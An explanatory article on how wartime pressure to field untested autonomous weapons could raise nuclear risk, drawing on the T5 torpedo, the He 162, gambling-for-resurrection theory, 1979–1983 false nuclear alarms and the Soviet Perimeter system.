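# Fielding autonomous weapons too early in wartime, and the risk to nuclear command and control

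## Autonomous weapons, human control and nuclear command: the terms and the argument

Countries at war put new weapons into service faster than countries at peace, and a country that expects to lose has little reason to wait for final tests. It may field a weapon (give it to units for use in operations) that it would have rejected in peacetime. If that weapon picks its own targets, skipping the tests leaves its users unsure what it will attack. Most of the resulting accidents would probably have only local effects, such as a wrecked truck or a friendly aircraft shot down. But an accident between states with nuclear weapons may escalate, because the other side must quickly decide whether it was deliberate, and because the forces and sensors involved may also serve nuclear purposes. Specialists disagree about how likely this is, partly because they use a few terms loosely.

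### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. This definition follows *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that governs such weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on lethal autonomous weapons notes that there is no agreed international definition.

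Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on its function, not on how advanced its technology is. A remotely piloted drone with an excellent camera and the newest navigation software is not an autonomous weapon if a pilot chooses the target and releases the missile. An autonomous weapon need not contain any artificial intelligence. A launcher that fires at whatever crosses its radar beam above a certain speed would qualify. A News, a Turkish broadcaster, drew the same distinctions in its account of the November 2026 treaty conference in Geneva, and added that, as a result, the person who switches on an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when, or where.

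The difficult word in the definition is "select". Many guided missiles steer themselves for the last part of their flight, but the Department of Defense still classes them as semi-autonomous because an operator chose the target before launch. That target can be a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. If the operator instead sends a munition to look for any tank of a given model, the operator has not selected the target. A munition used this way is autonomous, even though its seeker and software could be the same as those of a semi-autonomous missile.

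A decision-support system is software that sorts information, proposes targets or suggests courses of action to a person, who then decides. It cannot fire a weapon itself. How much protection this provides depends on how attentive the person is. People tend to trust a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, over other evidence in front of them, a habit known as automation bias. An officer who approves every target on a list within seconds has left most of the choice to the software, even though the equipment has not changed.

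### One weapon, three arrangements

Military writers describe the human role by its place in a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. As a hypothetical example, a warship might carry a missile battery on its deck to shoot down incoming missiles. The US directive provides for weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, and for automatic defence of crewed ships against attacks that come very fast or in great numbers.

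With a human in the loop, the radar finds an object and the software classifies and ranks it, but the battery fires only after an operator picks that object and authorizes the shot. With a human on the loop, the battery fires by itself at whatever matches its stored description of an enemy missile, while the operator watches a screen and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the battery also fires by itself, but nobody can intervene, for example because the operator has left the console or because the battery is on an uncrewed boat whose radio link the enemy has jammed.

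The Congressional Research Service contrasts supervised weapons with fully autonomous ones, while the Department of Defense counts both as autonomous because neither needs further input to fire. The department's usage is more helpful, since supervision sometimes gives an operator very little control. A missile flying at 300 metres a second that radar first detects at 15 kilometres leaves 50 seconds to respond. If four arrive together, an operator who wants to judge each of them has about 12 seconds per missile. Automatic mode exists for such moments, when a supervisor may learn of a mistake only after the battery has fired.

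The hardware is the same in all three arrangements. Rules may forbid a commander to change the setting, but the machine does not prevent it, so a military can drop a peacetime promise to keep a human in the loop within hours. Treaty negotiators use a broader phrase, "meaningful human control", for the degree of control people must keep over a weapon for it to be acceptable, but they have not agreed on what the phrase means.

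### The nuclear command chain

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, networks, people and procedures that warn of attack, support the decision on nuclear use and transmit the order. The American version comprises about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on nuclear command. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the task of NC3 as an "always/never" requirement. The forces must always be able to carry out a president's order, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without such an order. These demands conflict because every extra check against an unauthorized launch can also delay an authorized one.

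Nuclear command and control has five steps in sequence: detecting an attack, assessing it, deciding how to respond, transmitting the order and executing it. Machines do nearly all of the detecting. Infrared satellites pick up a missile's heat within minutes of launch, and ground radars then track the missile in mid-course.

Assessment is partly automated. Software merges the sensor data, calculates trajectories and likely points of impact, and raises an alert when the readings cross a preset threshold. In the American system, at least two independent kinds of sensor must detect the threat first, according to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), so a fault in one satellite should not be enough to trigger an alert. Officers in the command centres then check the alert against other data.

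In the United States, the decision to use nuclear weapons belongs to one person, the president, who confers over an emergency link with the defense secretary and the country's most senior military officers but needs nobody's consent. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, traces this "sole authority" to a 1948 National Security Council paper and describes it as largely a matter of policy tradition. In India and Pakistan, by contrast, collective bodies under the prime minister oversee nuclear weapons.

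Once the president has chosen, he identifies himself with codes on a card he carries. Software can then compose the authenticated message to the forces, and radio stations, satellites and relay aircraft carry it to the missile silos, bombers and submarines, whose crews execute it. People act at three points that matter here: when officers check an alert, when the president decides and when crews launch. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) records that seven nuclear-armed governments have promised, in one form or another, to keep the decision on nuclear use under human control. They have no agreed limits on what AI may do elsewhere in the chain.

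Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information about an attack and decide how to respond. According to the Congressional Research Service's paper on launch authority, a long-range missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and one launched from a submarine close to the American coast perhaps half as long.

Whether a leader must decide before the warheads land depends on what would survive if he waited. Launch on warning means launching nuclear weapons when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. Second-strike capability means the ability to retaliate after a nuclear first strike, typically with submarines that the attacker cannot find. A government sure of its second strike can wait to see whether a doubtful warning is real. If it fears that a first strike would destroy its missiles or its means of giving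 orders, it has a reason to launch on warning, and a false alarm can then start a nuclear war.

American analysts disagree about how much this matters for the United States. Critics of the prompt-launch option point to the false warnings of the Cold War. Its defenders reply that a president can always delay, and that he and his advisers would be unlikely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack. That reply is reasonable for a country with missile submarines at sea, but weaker for one with a small land-based force.

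### Accident, inadvertent escalation and unlawful use

An accident here means that a weapon does something nobody on its own side wanted, even if the weapon isn't broken. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that an autonomous system can follow its programming and still do something its commander would never have wanted from a soldier in the same situation. The US directive takes a similarly broad view of failure, with causes that include coding errors, operator mistakes, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations.

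Inadvertent escalation occurs when a war grows wider or more violent because of acts that were not intended to have that effect. An accident can cause it, but so can an attack that goes as planned. Suppose an air force bombs a radar that the enemy uses both to guide its air defences and to warn of nuclear attack. Even if the pilots hit their intended target and every weapon works, the enemy now has grounds to fear that a nuclear strike is coming.

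Deliberate unlawful use is a different problem from accidents or misunderstanding. Suppose a commander sends a weapon into a town knowing that it will kill civilians out of all proportion to any military gain, and the weapon works as he intended. Better testing addresses accidents, but it would not help here because the weapon is not at fault. Hotlines and advance notice of missile launches, which the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) gives as examples of risk-reduction measures, address misunderstanding between governments. Unlawful use calls for law and for people willing to enforce it. However, the side under attack sees only the damage and has to guess whether a fault or an order caused it.

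### The argument in steps

The argument that hasty fielding could end in nuclear use has five steps, and there is something to be said against each of them.

1. Pressure shortens testing. CNAS holds that competition can tempt states to cut test and evaluation short, and that such pressures have historically been highest immediately before and during wars. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) denies that an AI arms race exists at all, yet still warns that belief in one could lead competitors to cut corners. Neither work establishes that losers cut more corners than winners, which is a separate historical claim. On the other side, armed forces want weapons that work, and they have institutions with a strong interest in turning down weapons that do not. How those institutions hold up in an emergency is less clear; even the US approval rules allow a waiver for urgent military need.

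2. Less testing means more failures in use. Software that learns from data tends to do well in conditions that resemble the data and can fail abruptly elsewhere, and an enemy will go out of his way to create unfamiliar conditions. But many failures are harmless to everyone except the user. A munition that never finds a target is a waste of money. The argument needs failures of a particular kind, attacks on the wrong thing, and a crude weapon on a narrow stretch of front with nobody else nearby may produce few of those however little testing it has had.

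3. The other side reads the failure as intent, or failures follow each other too fast for anyone to stop them. CNAS observes that a human patrol can grasp an instruction to defend a territorial claim without starting a war, and that AI systems could not. It wrote this in 2021, before language models that can at least parse such an instruction, though whether a weapon would act on it sensibly in a confrontation is another matter. A bigger difficulty is timing. Misreading is most dangerous in a standoff between states that are not yet fighting, because in the middle of a war one more wrong strike seldom changes what the enemy believes. The pressure to skip tests, however, is strongest once the fighting is near or under way. The two conditions coincide mainly when a nuclear-armed state is itself losing, or when a nuclear power operates close to somebody else's war.

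4. Nuclear forces or their command systems become involved. Nobody has to aim at them. Many American command systems serve both nuclear and conventional operations, which Saltini and colleagues call the entanglement problem. There are indirect routes too. In Michael Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), drones and linked sensors that track mobile missile launchers or submarines could shake a state's confidence in its second strike, and the sheer pace of AI-enabled conventional war could push governments towards launch on warning, or towards giving local commanders authority to launch in advance. Horowitz, a political scientist, also supplies the best objection to this step. Leaders dislike tying their own hands over nuclear use, and the surer they are of their second strike, the less reason they have to run such risks.

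5. The people who could stop it lack time or sound information. This is where AI inside nuclear command enters the argument, and it can do so without any accident on a battlefield. A warning algorithm would have to learn from simulated attacks, since there is no large body of real ones, and a watch officer who trusted it too much might pass on an error that a more suspicious predecessor would have caught. The requirement for two independent sensors and the option to delay both count against this step, at least where they exist and where those in charge respect them under pressure.

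Because every step has to hold, the chance that any single accident ends in nuclear use must be very small, as sceptics rightly insist. But a long war can bring a great many accidents. If each wrong strike had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to nuclear use, the risk of nuclear use in a war with 1,000 such strikes would be nearly 10 per cent. These figures are illustrative. Nobody has an estimate of the real ones that deserves much confidence, and Horowitz concedes that AI has entered the nuclear domain too recently for an empirical assessment. For now, most of the usable evidence comes from older weapons, past alarms and simulations.

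## 1943–1945: untested weapons in losing wars, and why leaders field them

In May 1943 the Allies sank 41 German submarines, and Germany pulled its U-boats out of the North Atlantic. Fisher (1993), in *The Last Hurrah of the Wolf Packs*, writes that Karl Dönitz, the commander of the German navy, regarded this as a temporary setback that better weapons would soon reverse. At the end of the month he asked Hitler to help get one of those weapons, a torpedo for use against convoy escorts, to the boats before winter. Hitler agreed that everything possible must be done. The navy received the first torpedoes on 1 August, and in mid-September a group of 21 boats took them into action, according to WW2DB, a reference site on the war.

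The Germans called the torpedo the T5, or Zaunkönig (wren). It steered itself towards the sound of propellers, so it could also go after the wrong ship. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, dates serious German experiments with homing torpedoes to 1936 and lists an earlier, slower homing type, the T4. The defeats of 1943 hurried the last stage of development.

### How the T5 steered, and the danger to its own boat

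British naval intelligence worked out during the war how the T5 torpedo homed on ships. U-boat Archive's *German U-Boat Torpedoes and Mines* reproduces the analysts' summary, including the points they were unsure of. The T5 ran at about 24 knots for some 6,000 yards. It went straight for roughly the first 700 yards before its sound receivers switched on. Depending on how the crew had set it, it then carried on or perhaps circled until it came within range of propeller noise, which was around 300 yards for an escort doing 15 knots. The noise then controlled the steering, and the torpedo curved in behind the ship and tended to strike near the stern. The analysts thought it could turn within a circle about 150 yards across.

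This mechanism could not tell an enemy ship from a friendly one. The U-boat commander picked a ship to fire at, so under the US definition the T5 would count as semi-autonomous at most. But what it hit depended on which noise it met first, so Allied crews soon began using noise-makers to draw it away.

The torpedo could also home on the propellers of the U-boat that fired it. Its initial straight run was meant to carry it clear of the boat before homing began. WW2DB gives the length of this run as 400 metres, but Uboataces, an enthusiast site, gives 250. According to WW2DB, standing orders also required crews to dive to 60 metres after firing and stop the engines, which silenced the boat's propellers and put it well below the torpedo's running depth.

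The drill left little time, because a torpedo at 24 knots covers 400 metres in about 32 seconds and 700 yards in about 52. On 26 January 1944 U-boat command told all boats that, when they crash-dived after firing an acoustic torpedo from a bow tube, they must reach 30 metres "not in 60 seconds, but as quickly as possible". The order is in U-boat Archive's *F.d.U./B.d.U.'S War Log*, a translation of the command's daily log. A crew that took the full minute could still have been shallow, with propellers turning, when the torpedo began to home. Even then the boat would usually have been out of range, unless the torpedo circled or followed a ship back towards it.

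It is disputed whether a T5 ever sank the U-boat that fired it. Uboataces states that T5s sometimes turned on the boats that had fired them, which does not mean they sank any. The usual candidates are U-972 and U-377, which both disappeared in early 1944 with everyone aboard. Historians now tend to attribute the loss of U-972 to Allied warships, but nobody has found the wreck. The order of 26 January can't have been a knowing reaction to these losses, because two days later the log still showed both boats at sea. The evidence shows only that the navy took the danger seriously enough to drill against it.

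The best-documented loss of this kind in the war is that of the American submarine USS Tang, which sank in October 1944 after one of its own torpedoes circled back. The captain was among the survivors who described it. The torpedo had no homing device, and the United States was winning the war. That a weapon hits the side that fired it is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that its makers were desperate.

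### How failures came to look like hits

The T5 drill also limited what the navy could learn, because a crew hiding at depth could hear an explosion but not see what had exploded. In January 1944 U-571 reported a hit on a destroyer after a detonation 12 minutes into the torpedo's run. U-271 reported one after 11 minutes, though depth charges had kept it from observing the result. At full speed a T5 would have covered its 6,000 yards in under seven and a half minutes. British analysts thought a T5 could also go off in a ship's wake, near a depth charge, or as it sank at the end of its run. Some of these reported hits were probably misses.

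In January 1945 the Japanese naval attaché in Berlin put the hit rate of acoustic torpedoes at 43 per cent, according to ibiblio's *Armament*, a US Navy history based on decrypted German signals. WW2DB counts 77 ships lost to more than 700 shots, or about one ship for every nine shots. WW2DB's count leaves out ships that survived a hit, but that is unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

U-boat command acted on the optimistic reports. On 22 January 1944 it sent all boats Standing Order No. 49, which allowed commanders to fire T5s close together with other torpedoes, even though the other torpedoes could deflect the T5s, and lifted a restriction on using T5s in the tropics. It cited successes in both cases. Combat experience is a bad substitute for testing when users cannot tell a failure from a hit.

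None of this proves that the navy skipped tests on the T5. But on 5 January 1944 U-boat command acknowledged that builders had made and installed another new weapon of the same months, a 37 mm anti-aircraft gun for U-boats, so fast that they left out the usual thorough tests. The next day it ordered boats with the gun to charge their batteries on the surface, in daylight, in the Bay of Biscay, where Allied aircraft hunted them. It withdrew the order about a week later, for reasons unrelated to the gun. In the first months of 1944, reports of mechanical trouble with the gun far outnumbered reports of success, according to ibiblio.

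### The He 162 jet fighter

By the autumn of 1944 Germany had lost control of its skies. In early September the air ministry issued a requirement for a small, cheap jet fighter that semi-skilled workers could build largely out of wood. By the end of September it had chosen Heinkel's design, the He 162. The ministry planned to make at least a thousand a month, and some backers imagined that teenagers from the Hitler Youth could fly it after training on gliders. Adolf Galland, the general in charge of the fighter force, opposed the project and wanted more of the Me 262, a jet already in service, but his superiors overruled him.

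The prototype flew on 6 December, about three months after the requirement was issued, and lost an undercarriage door because of faulty glue. Four days later the test pilot, Gotthold Peter, demonstrated it to officials. During a fast, low pass the leading edge of the right wing broke off, and the aircraft rolled and crashed, killing him. Bombing had cut off the supply of the intended wood glue, and the acidic substitute weakened the joints. Heinkel strengthened the wing and flew a second prototype before the end of the month. Production, which the ministry had ordered before the first flight, continued throughout.

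One fighter wing took the He 162 into combat in April 1945. In a few weeks it lost about a dozen of the aircraft, most of them to engine failures, structural failures and other accidents.

Germany committed its jet to mass production and combat before it had the test results, and that matters more here than the short time from order to first flight. Lockheed built the prototype of the American P-80 jet in 143 days in 1943, and test pilots died flying the P-80 too. But the United States could wait, sending only a handful to Europe while engineers worked on the faults. Germany's decision mostly harmed its own pilots, because a pilot still chose what to shoot at. When a weapon chooses its own targets, some of the harm can fall on people who have no part in the decision.

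### Gambling for resurrection

A leader may take a risk with poor odds when the alternative is near-certain defeat. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. The phrase also describes the owners of an insolvent bank who make very risky loans. The owners keep the bank if the loans pay off, and somebody else bears the extra loss if they don't.

George Downs and David Rocke applied the idea to war in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (1994). They treat a leader as an agent whom the public can dismiss, but who knows more about the war than the public does. The public can't check his judgement directly, so it goes by results and removes him if he loses. The threat of removal discourages reckless wars, but it also gives a leader who is already losing a reason to keep fighting, because he expects to be removed anyway and a worse defeat would not add to his punishment.

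In *War and Punishment* (2000), Hein Goemans examines how defeat affects leaders under different kinds of regime. Democratic leaders who lose a war tend to be removed from office but are rarely killed. A dictator with an effective police state can often survive a modest defeat. Goemans finds the most dangerous incentives in regimes that repress their people somewhat but not enough to be safe. Their leaders can face exile, prison or death after even a modest defeat, so they have little to gain by settling for one. His main example is imperial Germany in the First World War. Its leaders held out for large gains as their prospects worsened, and in 1917 they gambled on unrestricted submarine warfare, which helped bring the United States into the war.

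Hitler's dictatorship falls outside that middle category, so on Goemans's account such a ruler might have had reason to seek a modest defeat. But from January 1943 the Allies demanded unconditional surrender, which ruled out a modest defeat.

A small calculation shows how this bears on testing. Suppose a leader has a chance p of winning the war and can field an untested weapon. With probability 0.3 the weapon works and raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points. With probability 0.5 it changes nothing. With probability 0.2 it fails badly and brings defeat. If he fields it, his chance of winning becomes

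0.3(p + 0.2) + 0.5p + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8p + 0.06.

This is greater than p only when p is below 0.3. Fielding the same weapon would raise a leader's chance from 5 to 10 per cent, but lower it from 80 to 70 per cent for a leader who was already likely to succeed.

The leader could instead test first. If tests catch every weapon that would have failed badly, so he never fields one, and the delay lowers his chance of winning by two percentage points, that chance is p + 0.06 − 0.02, or p + 0.04.

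| Chance of winning without the weapon | If he fields it untested | If he tests it first |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 9% |
| 30% | 30% | 34% |
| 80% | 70% | 84% |

Leaders with more to lose gain more from testing. In this example, a leader whose chance is below 10 per cent does better by skipping it, even though the tests are perfect and the delay is short.

The result depends on the leader not caring how bad a defeat is. If victory scores 1, ordinary defeat 0, and defeat after the weapon fails −c, fielding the untested weapon has an expected score of 0.8p + 0.06 − 0.2c. For a leader who expects to be hanged after any defeat, c is zero. Once c reaches 0.3, fielding the weapon is never better than holding it back, whatever the value of p.

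His calculation leaves out harm to third parties and the risk of nuclear war. If the weapon also had a one in a thousand chance of provoking a nuclear strike on another country, every figure in the table would stay the same.

It is debatable how much of 1943–1945 this explains. Dönitz expected that "losses would rise to an appalling height", as quoted by the history site Weapons and Warfare, and he fought on partly to make the Allies keep up the convoy system. In November 1943 he told his commanders that enemy forces busy with U-boats could not attack Germany. That is ordinary attrition, and an admiral with no fear for his own safety might have reasoned the same way. The decision to field the He 162 looks more like a gamble.

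### Nerve agents and repeating rifles

Germany's nerve agents, which it never used, fit the theory worst. German chemists discovered tabun and sarin in the late 1930s, and by 1945 the country had made roughly 12,000 tonnes of tabun. The Allies had nothing comparable. By early 1945 Hitler had no prospect of surviving defeat, and some of his associates urged him to use gas, but he never gave the order.

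Historians offer several reasons why Germany did not use its nerve agents. In 1943 Otto Ambros, a chemist and senior manager at the firm that made them, led Hitler to believe that the Allies could probably produce them too. The Allies also had far more bombers and could have retaliated against German cities with any kind of gas. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, testified after the war that sensible officers thought gas warfare insane for this reason. His testimony served his own defence, but the reasoning is sound whether or not he was truthful. Moral aversion is a weak explanation, because the regime was murdering prisoners with gas.

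Fear of retaliation fits the calculation if retaliation would wipe out the weapon's 20-point gain. The chance of winning with the weapon would then be 0.8p, which is worse than p for everyone. So a doomed leader should gamble only on a weapon that might change the result. He also needs subordinates to carry out the gamble, and many of them expect to outlive him and answer for it. The case offers some comfort about deliberate nuclear use but less about autonomous weapons, because an enemy who is already attacking with everything he has cannot threaten much more in reply to a new kind of drone.

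The US Civil War is a milder counterexample. Breech-loading and repeating rifles were mature technology when the war began, but leading Union generals distrusted them and preferred the familiar muzzle-loaders. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz cites research suggesting that the delay hurt the Union army. He calls this a trust gap, in which a technology works better than its potential users believe. But the Union had more men and more industry than its enemy, and its generals did not face execution if they lost, so the case is weak evidence about leaders who do. The Confederates, the weaker side, sent the submarine H. L. Hunley into action in 1864 after it had sunk twice and killed 13 men. It destroyed a Union warship and was lost with its whole crew.

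### When military caution holds

Armed forces want weapons that work, so they have their own reason to reject unsafe ones. Horowitz adds that they also want to keep control of their weapons, and that doubts about whether engineers can fully validate AI are already a main obstacle to its adoption in the American armed forces. Militaries do accept computer networks that they know hackers can enter, but Horowitz argues that these networks work well until someone attacks them, whereas an algorithm trained on poor data or applied to the wrong task can fail without an attack.

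This argument is strong when an armed force expects to use the weapon for years and its officers can refuse it. It is strongest for nuclear weapons, because governments value control over them above almost everything else, though Horowitz expects automation to be more tempting to states that doubt their second-strike capability. It is weaker when political leaders can overrule the professionals, as they overruled Galland. It fails if the professionals want the weapon themselves. Dönitz was a naval officer and did not have to force the weapon on a reluctant service, and the officers who sent U-boats to the surface in daylight knew that the boats' gun had not been through its tests.

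According to Horowitz, the danger is greatest when enthusiasm is high enough to get an algorithm into service while it still has serious reliability problems. A losing army needs much less enthusiasm to field such an algorithm. Its caution also depends on noticing failures, and the T5 reports suggest it may easily miss them.

### Keeping up in peacetime

States may also cut corners when they expect no war, because they fear that a rival will get ahead. In *Technology Roulette* (2018), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argues that pursuing military superiority leads states to adopt complex, opaque technologies that they cannot fully control, and that these will cause accidents and unintended effects even if no enemy exploits them. A state that gets ahead still faces this danger. The corner-cutting that Paul Scharre warns of in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* could leave both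 rivals with less reliable weapons and no advantage.

Peacetime competition works differently from looming defeat. A peacetime government expects to survive, so it has reason to consider the harm that a bad weapon or an accident could do. It also has time to find faults in exercises. Poor peacetime testing can also result from a lack of money, not only from competition. The US Navy could fund so little live testing of its Mark 14 torpedo before 1941 that crews spent much of the first two years of war discovering that it ran too deep and often failed to explode.

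Peacetime rivals can cooperate because each would gain from knowing that the other had kept up its tests, and both would lose from an accidental war. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modeled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, under which states would share information about their deployments of autonomous systems. A leader gambling for resurrection has no use for such an agreement, because mutual restraint would not prevent his imminent downfall.

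A desperate belligerent probably takes larger risks with its weapons than a state at peace. But peacetime pressure to field weapons early may still matter more for nuclear risk, because misreading is most dangerous between states that are not yet fighting.

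## 1979–1991: false nuclear alarms and the Soviet system for automatic retaliation

In the autumn of 1979 the United States was at peace, but it relied on unfinished missile-warning computers. They were inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, at the headquarters of NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. *NORAD’s Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, put the delay at five years. Several offices had managed parts of the project separately, and the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had made NORAD use standard military computers that did not suit the work. Engineers were testing new software on the machines that handled live warnings. NORAD had recommended a separate computer for tests but could not get the money, according to declassified documents in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

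### The simulated attack of November 1979

On 9 November a simulated Soviet attack from one of these tests appeared on NORAD's live display, and the system automatically sent the warning to other command posts. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, although the president was not on board.

Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, wrote in his memoirs that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was woken at three in the morning by a call reporting the launch of about 250 missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski, so his account is secondhand.

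Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, received some sensor data directly and noticed anomalies within a minute. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars were tracking none. The infrared satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. Senior officers in an emergency conference judged the attack false in less than six minutes. This account comes from a memorandum to Carter by Harold Brown, the defense secretary, which Odom (1979) forwarded through the White House in *NORAD False Alarm*. According to a conflicting headline from the National Security Archive, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles. Brown was reassuring a president, and his figure may make the system look faster than it was.

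Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats this account, but the National Security Archive calls it a distortion, because nobody has explained how the test data got into the live display. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force chief of staff that months of tests had failed to reproduce the exact fault, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD then got its separate test centre, which cost $16 million.

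### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In late May 1980, a circuit in the equipment that prepared the messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip, though NORAD later could not reproduce the failure in tests.

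The first false display, on 28 May, lasted six seconds. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two missiles launched from submarines, and soon afterwards 200. Within two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. After 12 minutes the Pentagon's screen also showed 200 missiles, followed by 220 land-based missiles shown as having landed. The emergency conference ended 32 minutes after the first missiles appeared on SAC's screen that morning, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). Before then, the Pacific Command's airborne command post had taken off, even though NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack.

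NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June it reproduced the error. SAC's crews started their engines again, and this alert lasted 17 minutes. Engineers had installed a software safeguard after the first incident, but it did not stop the second.

Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated, and their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), gives three reasons why the officers on duty disbelieved the data within minutes. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the numbers differed between command posts. NORAD's screens never showed the false data because they received their data by another route.

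The second and third reasons depended on luck. If a fault had sent every command post the same plausible number, only the sensor data would have shown that it was false. The senators concluded that the United States had not come close to starting a nuclear war, which seems right, since nobody had convened the final conference that brings in the president. But they also asked whether the crews could have recognized a real attack if stray data had preceded it. Brown worried that repeated false alarms would teach people to ignore a real one. Officers had met to evaluate possible threats to North America 78 times in 1979 and 69 times in the first half of 1980, or about twice a week.

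Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, was less reassured by how these incidents ended. He thought officials might have been more nervous, and might have launched bombers or done something worse, if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis.

### Petrov and the satellite alarm of 1983

Relations were much worse by 26 September 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on night duty at Serpukhov-15, the bunker that controlled the Soviet Union's Oko early-warning satellites. The computers reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more, according to *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022), which draws on a 1999 newspaper story. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected from high clouds reached a satellite at an unusual angle, and the software classified it as rocket exhaust.

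Petrov did not know this, but his crew had looked for visual confirmation of the launches and found none. His training had taught him to expect hundreds of missiles in an American attack, so an attack with only five made little sense to him. The satellite system had entered service only the year before, and he did not fully trust it. Soviet ground radars showed nothing either, but they could detect missiles only late in their flight, so at first the lack of radar detections proved little. He told the command centre above him that the alarm was false.

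The length of the alarm is uncertain. Podvig (2025) warns in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that almost no documentary evidence exists on Soviet nuclear accidents. Petrov later recalled that more than 20 minutes passed before he could be sure he had been right.

The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), which Podvig runs, praises Petrov's decision but disputes the popular claim that it prevented a nuclear war. At least three command centres stood between Petrov's and the political leadership, and officers at each would have assessed the alarm. The Soviet Union also planned to retaliate only after nuclear weapons had exploded on its territory. At most, its leaders would have issued a "preliminary command", which enabled the launch systems to carry out an order but was not itself an order to launch.

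Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command, disagreed. He argued that Soviet leaders would have chosen to retaliate if they had a report that an attack was under way and a couple of minutes to decide. Podvig has better evidence about procedure, though much of it comes from memoirs and interviews, but that evidence cannot settle how frightened people would act. Podvig accepts that the Soviet system technically allowed a launch on warning alone, and that the threshold for the preliminary command was not especially high. If Petrov had confirmed the alarm, the most likely bad result was probably that Soviet forces would have moved a step closer to launch in a very tense autumn.

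### How Perimeter worked

If a government waits for nuclear explosions before it retaliates, the first ones may kill everyone authorized to order retaliation. The Soviet Union built the Perimeter system to address this risk. It went into service in 1985, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, which draws on a *Wired* interview with Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces and General Staff.

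Perimeter could not act until the leadership had issued the preliminary command. They would issue it in a conference call that probably had to include the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. In peacetime, without that command, the launch systems physically could not execute an order.

The preliminary command also gave conditional authority to a small duty crew in an underground reserve command post. The crew had to confirm that nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory and that both the political leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone. It could then launch command rockets, which carried radio transmitters in place of warheads. The rockets would broadcast launch orders to the missile silos as they flew, bypassing every headquarters in between, and the surviving missiles would then launch.

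The National Security Archive calls Perimeter semi-automatic and has a few people in the bunker launching the rockets, although the system's nickname, the Dead Hand, suggests that it could work without a crew. Podvig reports that Soviet officials discussed a fully automatic mode in the 1980s, which leaders would have switched on in a period of danger and disclosed to the adversary. The documents he cites show that the idea lacked support among top leaders and that the system never operated in this way. These documents are the best evidence available, but they do not show how much freedom the duty crew had to decide against a launch.

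Yarynich argued that Perimeter made a hasty launch less likely, because a leader who received a doubtful warning could issue the preliminary command and wait. No missiles would fly after a false alarm, because there would be no explosions, but surviving forces would retaliate against a real attack even if the leader was dead. One Soviet document that Podvig cites assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

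The argument is sound for false warnings but weaker for events that really would meet the conditions. A single nuclear explosion in Moscow, perhaps from an accident or an unauthorized launch, could kill the leaders, destroy the central command post and meet the requirement for a nuclear explosion, all at once. If the preliminary command had already gone out, the decision would pass to the crew. Podvig notes that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for a single detonation, assuming it was an accident. A crew cut off from everyone would have had trouble making that judgement, and a fully automatic system could not have made it. When Blair learned of Perimeter, he was uneasy that so few people would hold the launch orders, with so much automation around them.

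The Soviet Union also did not tell the United States that its procedures favoured delayed retaliation. Perimeter could still reassure Soviet leaders, but it could not deter an American attack on them because it was secret.

### How far to believe an alarm

How much to trust an alarm depends partly on how likely an attack was before it sounded. Suppose a country's sensors detect 99 per cent of attacks and give a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. In peacetime the chance of an attack on any day might be one in a million. Over a million such days there would be about one attack and 1,000 false alarms, so about 0.1 per cent of alarms would signal a real attack.

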